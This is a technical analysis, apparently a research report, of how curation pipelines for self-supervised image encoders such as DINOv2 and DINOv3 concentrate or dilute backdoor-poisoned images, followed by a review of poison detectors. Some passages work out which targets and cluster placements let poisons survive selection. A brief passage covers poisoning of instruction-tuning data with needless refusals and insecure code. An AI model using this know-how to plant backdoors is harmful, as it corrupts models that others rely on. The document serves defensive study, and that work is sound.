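According to Meta AI (2023), the seeds came from about 25 datasets. Oquab and colleagues used an earlier encoder, trained on ImageNet-22k without labels, to compute embeddings of the seeds and the web images, then measured how similar the embeddings were. Their next step depended on the size of each seed dataset.

For datasets of more than a million images, they took the 32 web images nearest to each seed from ImageNet-1k, and the 4 nearest to each seed from ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks, a collection of photographs of famous places. For smaller datasets, such as Oxford Pets and Food-101, they divided the web pool into 100,000 clusters of similar images. If more than three seeds from a dataset matched a cluster, they drew 10,000 images from it. They kept at most a million images per small dataset. They also added three large datasets unchanged.

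| Part of the collection | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k, Google Landmarks and Mapillary street scenes, unchanged | 17.2 million | 12.1% |
| Web images nearest to ImageNet-22k seeds | 56.8 million | 40.0% |
| Web images nearest to ImageNet-1k seeds | 41.0 million | 28.8% |
| Web images nearest to Google Landmarks seeds | 6.3 million | 4.4% |
| Web images from clusters that matched smaller datasets | 20.8 million | 14.6% |
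| Total | 142.1 million | |

Selection therefore filled about 125 million places from a pool of 744 million.

### Calculating the concentration factor

The concentration factor is the poison fraction after selection divided by the poison fraction before it. Suppose a pool of N images contains m poisons, and selection keeps a share s of the poisons in a final collection of K images. The factor is (s × m / K) / (m / N), which simplifies to s × N / K. For DINOv2, N / K is 744 / 142.1, so the factor is about 5.2 × s.

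If selection keeps every poisoned image, their fraction of the dataset rises 5.2-fold. If it keeps them at the average rate for web images, 16.8%, their fraction falls to 0.88 times its original value, because the 17.2 million images from trusted datasets dilute the web images. The fraction stays the same if selection keeps 19.1% of the poisoned images.

To make up 0.5% of the final collection, an attacker would need about 710,000 poisoned images in the deduplicated pool in the first case and about 4.2 million in the second. Both numbers far exceed the few hundred images used in the laboratory attacks, so selection by seeds does not by itself make a high fraction practical.

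### Poisons that resemble no seed

Selection drops any web image that is far from every seed. The cluster method is quite strict. Oquab and colleagues list how many images they drew for each small dataset before applying the limit of a million, and these counts total 183 million. At 10,000 images per cluster, that is 18,300 matches, so at least four fifths of the 100,000 clusters matched none of the small datasets.

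*Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo, Khalidov and colleagues, 2024) describes this narrowness as a weakness because it may leave out many visual concepts that are common online. But it is an advantage for security, because a new product, a small brand or a private person may have no close match among the seeds, and selection could then discard most of the poisoned images aimed at that target. However, ImageNet-22k has 14 million images in about 22,000 categories, so few everyday objects lack a close match.

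Selection also limits very common content. Vo and colleagues grouped almost the same web pool into 10,000 clusters and found that 300 of them showed websites. If 3% of the images also show websites, the pool contains about 22 million of them. ImageNet-1k has a website category with about 1,300 seeds, which at 32 images per seed can retrieve at most 41,600 different images. Other seeds would retrieve more, but selection would probably still make poisons that look like website screenshots much rarer.

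### Poisons that resemble the seeds

An attacker who wants a classifier to label images as Rottweilers needs poisons that look like Rottweilers, and ImageNet-1k has about 1,300 Rottweiler seeds. The same is true of any other ImageNet category. The seeds are public, so an attacker can check whether a target is among them.

Whether selection makes Rottweiler poisons more common depends on how many other Rottweiler pictures are in the pool. The table assumes that each of the 41,600 places around the Rottweiler seeds goes to a different Rottweiler picture as long as there are enough of them, and that poisoned and clean ones are equally likely to be selected.

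| Rottweiler pictures in the pool | Share that selection keeps | Concentration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | all | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 42% | 2.2 |
| 218,000 | 19% | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4% | 0.2 |

Selection concentrates the poisoned images if fewer than about 218,000 pictures in the pool, or one in 3,400, show the targeted dog breed. Most breeds are probably rarer than that online, though no one has published a count for this pool.

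When a category has more pictures than places, selection multiplies the frequency of its poisons by the category's share of the final collection divided by its share of the pool. This makes dogs as a whole an attractive target even though they are common. ImageNet-1k has well over 100,000 dog pictures, which account for at least 3.2 million places, or 2.3% of the final collection. If 1% of the pool showed dogs, selection would make dog poisons about 2.3 times as common.

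The cluster method can either concentrate poisoned images or filter them out. For Oxford Pets, Oquab and colleagues drew 2.75 million images and kept a million. If they discarded the excess at random, each poisoned image they had drawn had a 36% chance of being kept, enough for this method alone to multiply the share of poisoned images by 1.9. For Food-101, they drew 21.67 million images, so the chance was under 5% and the share would be multiplied by about 0.24.

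Concentration matters under only one of the three rules for extrapolating from small experiments. If an attack's success depends on the poison fraction, a fivefold rise in that fraction helps the attacker a lot. If it depends on the number of poisons, selection can only hurt the attacker, unless it repeats images. If it depends on the poisons' share of their category, selection changes little, because it keeps clean Rottweiler pictures at the same high rate as poisoned ones. With 650 poisons among 20,000 Rottweiler pictures, the share would fall slightly, from 3.3% to 3.1%, because ImageNet-22k adds at least 1,300 clean Rottweiler pictures.

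Developers are unlikely to give up seeds for security reasons, because seeds improve the encoder. Siméoni and colleagues trained one encoder on raw Instagram images and another, for the same number of steps, on Instagram images they had selected with seeds. In a test of recognising plant and animal species, the encoder trained on selected images scored 86.0%, compared with 70.1% for the one trained on raw images. For DINOv3 itself, they drew 10% of the training batches from ImageNet-1k alone, so these batches cannot contain poisoned images from Instagram.

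### Whether the collection repeats images

The ceiling of 5.2 assumes that each poison appears in the collection at most once, which may not be true. One web image can be among the nearest neighbours of several seeds. Oquab and colleagues call these collisions, and usually took only 4 neighbours per seed because taking more led to more collisions.

Their published totals suggest that they counted an image again each time another seed retrieved it. ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 seeds, and the total they report for it, 40,997,344, is exactly 32 times that number. The totals for ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks are also exact multiples of their seed counts. If they had deleted repeats without replacing them, the totals would be lower.

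The overlap between two of the seed sets is a second sign of repeats. ImageNet-22k includes the categories of ImageNet-1k, so nearly all the ImageNet-1k images served as seeds twice. The 4 nearest neighbours of an image are always among its 32 nearest, so the two searches should have returned about 5 million of the same images. The total of 142,109,386 is the sum of all the parts, with nothing subtracted for this overlap.

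The totals also imply exactly 10,000 images from every matched cluster, a suspiciously round number, while a pool of 744 million images in 100,000 clusters averages 7,440 per cluster. Either all the matched clusters were unusually large, or the figures count some images more than once, or they are nominal.

This doesn't prove that DINOv2 trained on repeated images. Oquab and colleagues could have replaced each repeat with the next-nearest image, which would give the same totals, though they describe no such step. They could also have removed repeats after compiling the figures. They released the models and training code, but the collection is not public, according to Codesota's *LVD-142M*, a page in an online dataset catalogue, so outsiders can't count the repeats.

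If the repeats stayed, the concentration factor could be much higher than 5.2. With both ImageNet searches counted, the Rottweiler seeds fill 1,300 × 36 = 46,800 places. If the pool has 20,000 Rottweiler pictures, each appears 2.3 times on average, and the factor becomes 12. With only 5,000, it would be 49. But extra copies of a poison are probably less useful to an attacker than new poisons.

If Oquab and colleagues removed the repeats later, the final collection was smaller than 142 million images and the ceiling was again higher than 5.2. With 100 million different images, for example, the ceiling would be 7.4. A developer can at least easily prevent a poisoned image from gaining extra copies by keeping each web image only once.

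### Images that are neighbours of many others

Some pictures in a category would be repeated more than others. In collections of embeddings, a few items, called hubs, are often among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many items, called antihubs, are among the nearest neighbours of none. Researchers call this pattern hubness.

*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains why some points become neighbours of many others, using points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions. Two random points x and y lie in almost perpendicular directions from the centre, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is about ‖x‖² + ‖y‖², the sum of their squared distances from the centre. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore slightly closer to every other point, and becomes a neighbour of many of them.

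DINOv2's selection used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so this exact mechanism does not apply. But Salvy and colleagues trace hubness to a more general cause, uneven density. An item's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its more crowded side, so items in crowded regions become nearest neighbours of many others. They found that neither scaling real embeddings to equal length nor using a larger sample removes the effect.

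For Rottweilers, this probably means that many seeds would retrieve the same typical photograph and none would retrieve an unusual one. Some poisoned images would therefore be left out even when there are more places than pictures, so the factors in the table are upper estimates if the developer keeps each image once. If the developer keeps repeats, other poisoned images would gain many copies.

Attackers can also create hubs deliberately. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) shows that slightly altering a single image can make a search system return it for unrelated searches. One altered image came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text searches, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub. Known methods of reducing natural hubness did not stop hubs aimed at a particular subject.

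This result probably overstates the threat to DINOv2's selection. The text searches covered only 5,000 images, whereas DINOv2 chose each seed's neighbours from 744 million, so an altered image would have to be closer to the seed than almost all of them. It would also have to work as a poison once selected. No one appears to have tested whether an image can do both.

### How a trigger affects selection

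All these estimates assume that selection treats a poisoned picture of a Rottweiler like a clean one. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how a patch changes an image's distance from DINOv2's seeds, but the original experiments provide indirect evidence. Pasting the patch onto other pictures rarely made a classifier built on an unpoisoned encoder mistake them for the target category, so the patch doesn't pull pictures strongly towards that category's seeds. It could still push a Rottweiler picture slightly away from them.

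A small shift should matter little for a rare category, where selection keeps nearly every picture. It could matter much more for a common one. If there are a million Rottweiler pictures and selection keeps only the closest 41,600, or about 4%, a small shift could move many poisoned pictures below the cutoff.

Two studies of other selection methods give mixed hints. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) reports that blending logos into pictures barely changed a common score of how well pictures match their captions. This result may not apply to matching images with seeds, and a patch with hard edges may have a larger effect. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied active learning, in which a model picks the images it is least sure about for people to label. They note that a trigger can change the model's certainty and so make a poisoned image less likely to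 be selected.

The effect of selection on composite poisons is harder to predict, because the object, the trigger and the background all affect the embedding. A cut-out Rottweiler on a beach may be closer to beach seeds than to Rottweiler seeds. It could still enter the collection, since resembling any seed can be enough for an image to be selected. A developer can safely ignore a composite only if its layout is so unusual that it resembles no seed.

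### Measured concentration in other selection systems

The closest measurements come from language models. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that score examples of instructions and answers and keep the best ones for training. It uses the same concentration factor, S_p / (r × S_p + (1 − r) × S_c), where r is the fraction of the pool that is poisoned, and S_p and S_c are the shares of poisoned and clean examples that are kept. When poisons are rare, this is roughly S_p / S_c, so selection concentrates poisons if it keeps them more often than clean examples.

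The results depended on both the selection program and the kind of poison. One program concentrated examples of needless refusals 6.07-fold but removed all the examples of insecure code. Another slightly diluted the refusals, to 0.93 times their original share, and concentrated the insecure code 6.67-fold. A program that keeps 15% of its pool, the cutoff that Ren and colleagues plot, can concentrate poison at most 6.67-fold, so this one apparently kept every example of insecure code.

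In these tests the attacker adapted the poisons to the program's scores. Without adaptation, the first program concentrated the refusals only 1.21-fold. A poison aimed at an image encoder may need less adaptation, because it already has to look like the target category, and selection by seeds favors images that do.

Selection can also favor material that protesters publish. In their study of anti-AI communities, Zhang and colleagues applied a widely used quality classifier to text from Poison Fountain, and 42.6% passed, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. This classifier alone would have made the faulty text almost four times as common relative to ordinary pages. The researchers also tested published poison datasets against clean versions of the same data, and the survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

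In Zhi and colleagues' experiments, poisons made up 0.5% to 1% of the image pool, and the attacker altered them to make the model less certain. The backdoor succeeded up to 94% of the time. But the attacker had access to the model that selected the images, and people labeled the selected images correctly, which tied the trigger to the target category. An attacker targeting DINOv2 would have no such labels.

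*TraceGuard* (2026) points out that filters for captioned images select for quality, not safety, so they can also concentrate poisons. Gupta and Passerone describe one filter from DataComp, a benchmark for ways of selecting training data, that keeps the 30% of image-caption pairs that match best. If the captions of poisoned images describe them well, such a filter could make poisons up to 3.3 times as large a share of the dataset.

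Ren and colleagues propose checking whether selection favours any one supplier. For web images, a developer could count how many pictures selection keeps from each website. If one site hosted 650 poisons, selection at the average rate would keep about 109, so keeping all 650 would be a clear warning. But a Rottweiler breeder's site would trigger the same warning, and an attacker could spread the poisons over many sites. Their second defence keeps only examples that two very different programs both rank highly. It reduced the factor for insecure code from 6.67 to 0, but it would probably do little against a patched Rottweiler, because most encoders would place it near other Rottweilers.

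### Measuring the factor directly

Researchers could measure the concentration factor by extending the proposed deduplication test. After removing near-duplicates from the pool, they would repeat DINOv2's selection with a public encoder and ImageNet images as seeds. They could see how the trigger affects selection by comparing how often poisoned images and the same images without the trigger are kept. The share of other images of the category that are kept would show whether selection favours the category as a whole.

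*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides a partial model for text. It follows web pages containing planted comments through three filters, which passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, or 5.5% overall. The concentration factor also depends on how often ordinary pages survived. If 2% of them did, for example, the filters would have concentrated the planted text.

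The image test should therefore measure what fraction of the poisons and of all web images survive selection, and how many seeds retrieve each poison. It should cover rare and common categories, some targets with no close seed, and both patched and composite poisons. With a pool of only a million web images and all of ImageNet-1k as seeds, there would be 41 retrieval places for every image, so selection would keep a far larger share of the pool than it did for DINOv2. The researchers could avoid this by reducing the number of seeds in proportion to the pool, and by repeating the test with pools of 10 million and 100 million images.

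## Whether cluster-balanced sampling dilutes or multiplies poisoned images

DINOv3's developers filled the largest part of their collection without seed images, by sorting their pool into clusters of similar pictures and drawing roughly equal numbers from each. This cuts common content heavily and leaves rare content almost untouched, so a poisoned image is more likely to be kept if it falls into a small cluster.

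### How the method evens out a pool

Some subjects are far more common online than others, and this imbalance harms self-supervised learning. When Vo and colleagues made ImageNet's class sizes very uneven, the accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder fell from 82.7% to 57.0%. Their curation method restores the balance without labels.

It builds on k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each embedding to its nearest centre. Applied once, k-means handles rare content badly. Vo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 points packed between 0.9 and 1.1, two points at 2 and two at 3. The natural centres are 1, 2 and 3, which give a sum of 16.7. Splitting the dense group in two and assigning the four rare points to a single centre lowers the sum to about 5.2 (they give 6.0), so this clustering is better by the k-means criterion.

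To correct this, Vo and colleagues run k-means again on the centres, then on the centres of those clusters, and so on. In theory, k-means centres have a density proportional to p^(d/(d+2)), where p is the density of the data and d is the number of dimensions. The centres are therefore spread slightly more evenly than the data, and each further round applies the same exponent again, making the spread more even. At each level above the first, they also repeat the clustering ten times using only points near the existing centres, so their four-level version runs k-means 31 times.

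An exponent of 1 would leave the imbalance unchanged, and 0 would remove it. For embeddings of 1,024 numbers, 31 rounds give an exponent of 0.94, which barely reduces the imbalance. If images vary in only about 20 independent ways, the exponent is 0.05. The 0.05 figure is probably closer, since extra levels clearly evened out the clusters in the web pool.

Sampling starts at the top level. To select about K images, the program finds the quota n that brings Σ min(n, s_j) closest to K, where s_j is the size of cluster j. It takes n images from each cluster that has at least n, and every image from smaller clusters, without repeating any. It then divides each cluster's share among its sub-clusters by the same rule and picks images at random at the lowest level.

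### Three documented pipelines

The last column of the table is the pool size divided by the number of images kept. This is the highest possible concentration factor, reached if sampling keeps every poison in a group.

| Pipeline | Pool before sampling | Clusters, from lowest to highest level | Images kept | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | 743 million | 10 million, 500,000, 50,000, 10,000 | 100 million | 7.4 |
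| DINOv3, main part | about 17 billion | 200 million, 8 million, 800,000, 100,000, 25,000 | 1,689 million | about 10 |
| EndoDINO, largest set | 112 million | 5 million, 250,000, 25,000, 5,000 | 10 million | 11 |

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues clustered Instagram images by their DINOv2 embeddings. The only screening they describe is Instagram's own moderation, which looks for harmful content and isn't designed to catch a coloured square added to a photo of a dog. The first million training steps used 4,096 images each. Even if every batch except the 10% reserved for ImageNet-1k had come from the clustered images, those steps would have used each clustered image only about 2.2 times on average.

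Like seed selection, clustering improves the encoder, so developers are unlikely to give it up. In the same species test, an encoder trained on clustered images scored 81.3%, about 11 points higher than one trained on raw images. The full mixture, which adds seed-selected images and public datasets, reached 87.0%.

Dermyer and colleagues used the same method to draw training sets of 100,000 to 10 million frames for EndoDINO, their encoder for images of the digestive tract. In a test of grading bowel inflammation, a million frames chosen this way gave a slightly better score than a million random ones (0.706 compared with 0.695).

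The method can also sharply reduce common content. Vo and colleagues report that nine of the 50 largest clusters in their pool showed bedrooms, other indoor scenes or buildings. These clusters held more than 35 million images, about 5% of the pool, but sampling kept only about 600,000 of them, which made up 0.6% of the final set. A poisoned image that looked like an ordinary bedroom photograph would have had a concentration factor of about 0.13.

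### Where 1,000 poisons might fall

Suppose a developer samples 100 million images from a pool of 1 billion, using 10,000 top-level clusters. If nearly all the clusters can fill their quota, it is 10,000 images per cluster. An attacker has placed 1,000 poisoned images in the pool, or 0.0001% of the total.

| Where the poisons fall | Size of the cluster | Poisons kept | Concentration factor | Category share before and after |
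|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread among ordinary dog photographs | 10 million | about 1 | 0.01 | 0.01% and 0.01% |
| Among pictures of a rare category | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 20% and 20% |
| Patched dogs in a cluster of their own | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01% and 9% |

In this example, sampling makes poisons rarer if their cluster is larger than the average of 100,000 images and more common if it is smaller. The largest increase is tenfold, which occurs when the cluster is no larger than the quota.

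The last row is the most worrying, because the patched images' share of the category rises about 900-fold. Sampling cuts 10 million clean dogs to 10,000 but keeps every patched one. If an attack's success depends on that share, sampling removes much of the protection that a common category might have. The share would rise less if dogs filled many top-level clusters. With 20 clusters, 200,000 clean dogs would remain, and the patched ones would make up 0.5%.

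If an attack's success depends on the fraction of images that are poisoned, the same quotas protect the developer. A single top-level cluster can supply only about 1/25,000 of the main part of DINOv3's dataset, or roughly 68,000 images, though somewhat more if many other clusters are too small to fill their quotas. To reach the 0.5% poison rate in the Rottweiler experiment, an attacker would have to fill about 125 such clusters entirely with poisons. If only the number of poisons matters, sampling cannot help the attacker, just as seed selection cannot when it keeps each image once.

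Patched dogs might also split off from other dogs lower in the hierarchy. In the clustering by Vo and colleagues, a top-level cluster has on average five sub-clusters, each with ten of its own. If the patched dogs formed one of the five sub-clusters, their quota would be 2,000 and all of them would survive. If they formed one of the fifty clusters at the next level, 200 would survive, a factor of 2. If they split off only at the lowest level, into about ten of the 100,000 tiny clusters of dogs, about one would survive, the same as if they had not split off.

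The effect also depends on the size of the final set. EndoDINO's smallest set had 100,000 frames, or about 20 for each of the 5,000 top-level clusters. If 1,000 poisoned frames had formed one of those clusters, only about 20 would have been kept, but their share of the dataset would have risen about 22-fold.

### What a clean encoder groups together

Rare categories are the easiest case to judge because the method keeps small clusters by design. In *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (Chen, 2025), which used microscope images, sampling used up all the images in the smallest top-level clusters, and every set that used more than 1% of the data stayed noticeably unbalanced. An attacker who targets a rare category can therefore expect most poisoned images to survive if the category has its own cluster.

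For a common category, the effect of cluster-balanced sampling depends on whether the trigger separates the poisoned images from the others. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* reports that images with the same trigger lie close together whatever they show. But this was mainly in encoders trained on the poisoned images, whereas a developer normally clusters the pool with an encoder trained earlier on other images.

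Their tables also cover that situation. They measured how much the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between pictures from various classes, then repeated this on encoders trained on three other collections that contained no poisons. The table gives the rise for four training methods.

| Trigger | Collection it was made for | Encoders trained on the poisons | Encoders trained on other, clean collections |
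|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 to 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | 0.004 to 0.006 | 0.000 to 0.004 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 to 0.31 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | about 0 | about 0 |
| BLTO | CIFAR-10 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| BLTO | ImageNet-100 | 0.11 to 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Noisy Alignment | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 to 0.56 | −0.03 to 0.10 |
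| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | 0.14 to 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

In clean encoders, most triggers barely moved images closer together. BLTO was the main exception, which fits the earlier finding that its trigger affects clean encoders. These results suggest that a dog image with a trigger patch would usually stay in a cluster with other dog images, and cluster-balanced sampling would then make it rarer.

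This evidence is indirect, because the encoders were small ResNet-18s, not DINOv2, and the patch on ImageNet-100 was tiny. A rise in average similarity also doesn't show whether k-means would form a separate cluster. The lowest-level clusters of Vo and colleagues separated pictures by background, viewpoint and lighting, so a large patch could plausibly separate some dogs at that level. Separation there would make little difference to how many poisoned images survive sampling.

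*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) found that clustering DINOv2 embeddings recovered the classes of CIFAR-10 with 82% accuracy, but did little better than chance at telling which web collection an image came from. This suggests that clusters mostly reflect what images show. However, the differences between web collections may be much subtler than a coloured square.

It is harder to predict which cluster composite poisons would fall into. Dai and colleagues tested pictures with the trigger alone, not the composites used for training. The composites' side-by-side layout may be more distinctive than the trigger, so a clean encoder might group them with other collages. Sampling would then remove most of them if people have posted millions of collages, but it would keep them all if they formed a small cluster of their own.

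Some pipelines would thin out such a cluster before balanced sampling. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to imitate other encoders. They first discarded images whose similarity to another image in the same cluster exceeded 0.85. If poisons are similar enough to form their own cluster, this step may remove many of them. Balanced sampling then kept 40 million of 64 million images, so it could increase the remaining poisons' share of the dataset by a factor of at most 1.6.

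### When the clustering encoder is itself poisoned

Developers do not always have a suitable encoder trained on other data. For satellite images, Vo and colleagues clustered the pool with an encoder they had trained on the same pool. *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) did the same with about 3.2 million pictures of ice crystals. If such a pool contained enough poisoned images to plant a backdoor, the clustering encoder would have the backdoor too, and the high similarities in the third column of the table would apply.

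The poisons would not necessarily form their own cluster. A successful backdoor moves triggered pictures towards the target category, so pictures of dogs with the patch might end up among clean pictures of dogs, and poisons showing other things might join them. If the target category were common, sampling would then remove most of the poisons.

For ordinary web images, developers have a good reason besides security to use an encoder trained separately from the pool they are clustering. When Vo and colleagues clustered their web pool with an encoder trained on that pool instead of one trained on ImageNet-1k, accuracy on a set of difficult photographs fell from 66.4% to 39.6%. DINOv3 and EndoDINO both used DINOv2, which was trained separately from their pools but also learned mostly from web images. Someone who had planted a backdoor in DINOv2 could therefore have influenced how later developers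 grouped images with the same trigger.

### Whether developers look at the clusters

Clustering could also help a defender, because a person can check a few images from each cluster instead of the whole collection. *Scaling Taxonomy-Free Image Labeling with Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar method for billions of images, where a vision-language model labels each cluster from the images nearest its centre. At ten seconds per cluster, one person could review DINOv3's 25,000 top-level clusters in about 70 hours. The 800,000 clusters at the middle level would take about 2,200 hours, and the 200 million at the lowest level would take more than 500,000 hours.

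A review is most likely to find poisons in the small clusters where sampling concentrates them, as long as the trigger is visible. In the rare category from the example, one picture in five is poisoned, so ten random pictures would include at least one poison 89% of the time. Among the 10 million dogs, the chance would be 0.1%. Reviewing pictures near the centre of a cluster may expose fewer poisons than reviewing random ones, because a trigger can push a picture towards the edge.

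There is little sign that developers do this to look for poisons. Dermyer and colleagues mention a "subjective review" of their clusters, but they did it to judge how well the clustering worked. Huang and colleagues filter out corrupt files, extreme shapes and severe blur. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the quality of individual images.

Dropping small, odd clusters would defeat the purpose of the method. Dermyer and colleagues credit part of EndoDINO's success to curation that keeps images with blur, glare or poorly cleaned bowels, which might look useless to a non-specialist.

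An easier change would be to pick the images nearest the centre of each lowest-level cluster instead of random ones. Vo and colleagues tried this for other reasons. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.7%, and accuracy on the difficult photographs fell only from 66.4% to 64.3%. Picking central images might remove poisoned images at the edges of large clusters, but it would remove none from a cluster that sampling keeps whole.

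### Measuring survival on a public pool

Researchers could add balanced sampling to the proposed tests of deduplication and seed selection. They would compute DINOv2 embeddings for a public pool of, say, 100 million web images plus the poisons, then run the code that Vo and colleagues published. This is also practical on a smaller scale, since *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* used the same sampling method with DINOv2 embeddings and 50,000 clusters at the lowest level.

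The researchers could use the same mix of poisons, with faint triggers added. They would cluster copies without triggers in a separate run so that neither version affected how the other was grouped. They would record the level at which the poisons separated from clean pictures of the same category, the size of the resulting cluster and the share of poisons that sampling kept. Dividing that share by the share of clean pictures kept would show how much the poisons had gained within their category. For patched dog pictures, a ratio near 1 would mean that sampling keeps them at about the same rate as other dog pictures, while a ratio of 100 would mean that the trigger had given them their own cluster, or nearly so.

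The number of poisoned images should vary from about 100 to 100,000, because a small group may not get its own cluster centre and a large one will exceed its cluster's quota. The researchers should also scale the number of clusters to the size of the pool. With DINOv3's 25,000 top-level clusters, a pool of 100 million images would average only 4,000 per cluster, instead of DINOv3's 680,000, and even a modest group of poisoned images would be large relative to a cluster.

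## Whether poison detection is affordable for a billion images

Deduplication and selection remove some poisoned images incidentally, and several groups have built tools specifically to detect them. Running one on 1.2 billion images would cost less than it might seem. Accuracy is the harder problem, because false alarms can easily outnumber a few hundred poisons among hundreds of millions of images.

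PatchSearch and outlier detectors need an encoder already trained on the suspect images. Gupta and Passerone's classifier needs only a public encoder and some examples of altered images. BackdoorIDS, DeDe, DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense can check the images people later give to a trained encoder instead of scanning the collection.

### Searching for the patch

Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch to find triggers that cover a small part of an image but strongly affect its embedding. It has six steps:

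1. Train an encoder on the suspect collection and sort the embeddings into 1,000 clusters.
2. Take two random images from each cluster and find the 60-by-60-pixel square in each that did most to place the image in its cluster.
3. Paste each square onto 1,000 other images and count how many of them move to the square's cluster. A working trigger should move many, and a piece of lawn only a few.
4. Drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest counts, take two more images from each of the others, and repeat until no clusters remain.
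5. Train a small classifier to recognise the 20 highest-scoring squares, run it on the whole collection and delete every image it flags.
6. Train a new encoder on the remaining images.

When ImageNet-100 contained 650 poisoned images and the encoder was trained with BYOL, the defense removed 98% of the poisoned images and about 480 clean ones. False positives for the target category fell from 2,080 to 33, compared with 25 for an encoder that was never poisoned. Accuracy on clean images barely changed.

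PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object, so a faint pattern like CTRL's should escape it. It also depends on how well the first encoder learned the backdoor, which is why it failed with MoCo v2 and a ResNet-18, and the group had to clean that collection using a transformer instead. A defender who saves money by searching with a small encoder could miss poisons that a larger one would learn from.

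The search would also need changes for a much larger collection. In ImageNet-100 the clusters average 127 images, so 650 poisoned images can fill several of them. If DINOv2's 142 million images were split into 1,000 clusters, the average cluster would hold 142,000. Even if all 650 poisoned images fell into one such cluster, two random images from it would include a poisoned one less than 1% of the time. Keeping the average at 127 images would take about 1.1 million clusters.

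### Looking for isolated images

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* describes a simpler method for captioned images. The researchers train a CLIP model on the suspect data, compute an embedding for every image, and look for embeddings with unusually few others nearby. Let d(q) be the distance from image q to its 16th nearest neighbour. One of their scores is the average of d(q)/d(o) over the 16 nearest neighbours o. A score well above 1 means q is more isolated than its neighbours. To save time, they compare each image with a random batch of about 2,000 others instead of the whole collection.

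The method works because poisoned images are rare. If 0.01% of the images are poisoned, most batches contain none and few contain more than one. The model has learned to place images with the trigger far from ordinary ones, so a poisoned image that is the only one in its batch has no close neighbours there.

In the main test, the attacker put a patch on unrelated pictures and gave them captions about bananas. Deleting the 10% of images with the highest scores and retraining cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%.

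Poisons for an image-only encoder are more like those in another test, where the attacker patched only pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. To catch 95% of these, the detector had to flag 11% of the clean images, compared with 0.25% in the main test. With a transformer instead of a ResNet-50, it had to flag 79% of the clean images, although the attack succeeded only 19% of the time on that model.

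The researchers also ran the detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poisons. It found placeholder pictures that websites show when the original is gone, and 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes, all with the same caption. The researchers then searched for a pattern that would make a model match any picture to that caption, and found one that worked on 92% of ImageNet test pictures with their own model and 99% with a public model trained on a larger, related collection. They call this an unintentional backdoor.

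As a control, they repeated the search with a caption about great white sharks, and the patterns worked only 45% and 13% of the time. But they started the cake search from a picture of a cake and the shark search from random values, so the comparison favours the cake. There is no evidence that anyone planted the cake pictures to cause harm, but finding them shows that a detector can find repeated material that a developer would want to know about.

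### Training a classifier on known poisons

Gupta and Passerone avoid training on the suspect data. They alter copies of ordinary pictures with a standard method for making adversarial examples. They compute embeddings for the originals and the altered copies with ImageBind, a public encoder, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. With as few as 100 training examples, their best classifier correctly sorted all the remaining pictures in a set of 1,000. It also did well on two collections of faces, but was weaker against a subtler way of making adversarial examples.

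These results are weak evidence about detecting backdoors. The altered images contained noise designed to fool an already trained classifier and had no trigger, and Gupta and Passerone did not train an encoder on them. About half of the 176,200 test images were altered, whereas a web collection might contain a few poisoned images per million. A similar classifier could probably learn to recognise a known patch, as the fifth step of PatchSearch does, but if an attacker chose a new trigger, the developer would have no examples of it to train on.

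### Checking pictures at a finished encoder

A company that has downloaded an encoder can check each new picture before relying on its embedding. *BackdoorIDS* does this with only the picture and the suspect encoder. It divides the picture into 256 squares, hides them one by one in random order, and records the embedding at each stage until three quarters are hidden. An ordinary picture's embedding should drift gradually as its content disappears, while the embedding of a picture with a trigger should hardly move until too much of the trigger is hidden, then jump. A clustering program groups the embeddings, using the spread of the first five to decide how close two must be to belong together. If it finds more than one group, BackdoorIDS treats the picture as triggered.

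DEFUSE, by Chen and colleagues, fine-tunes a public image generator to reconstruct pictures from the suspect encoder's embeddings, then uses DINOv2 to compare each reconstruction with the original. If the encoder has a backdoor, a picture of a cat with the trigger may come back as a lorikeet, and the low similarity exposes the picture as poisoned. DeDe, an earlier method, also reconstructs pictures but compares pixels.

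*The Platonic Defense* compares a suspect encoder with two trusted ones. Separately trained encoders tend to treat the same pictures as similar, so a small network can learn from clean images whether the suspect encoder's embedding fits the trusted encoders' embeddings. It can flag a mismatch or replace the suspect embedding with one that fits. Replacement cut the average success rate of seven attacks on a DINO encoder from 99% to 3%. The attacker in this scenario controls the encoder's training, so the 99% does not indicate how well poisoning web images would work.

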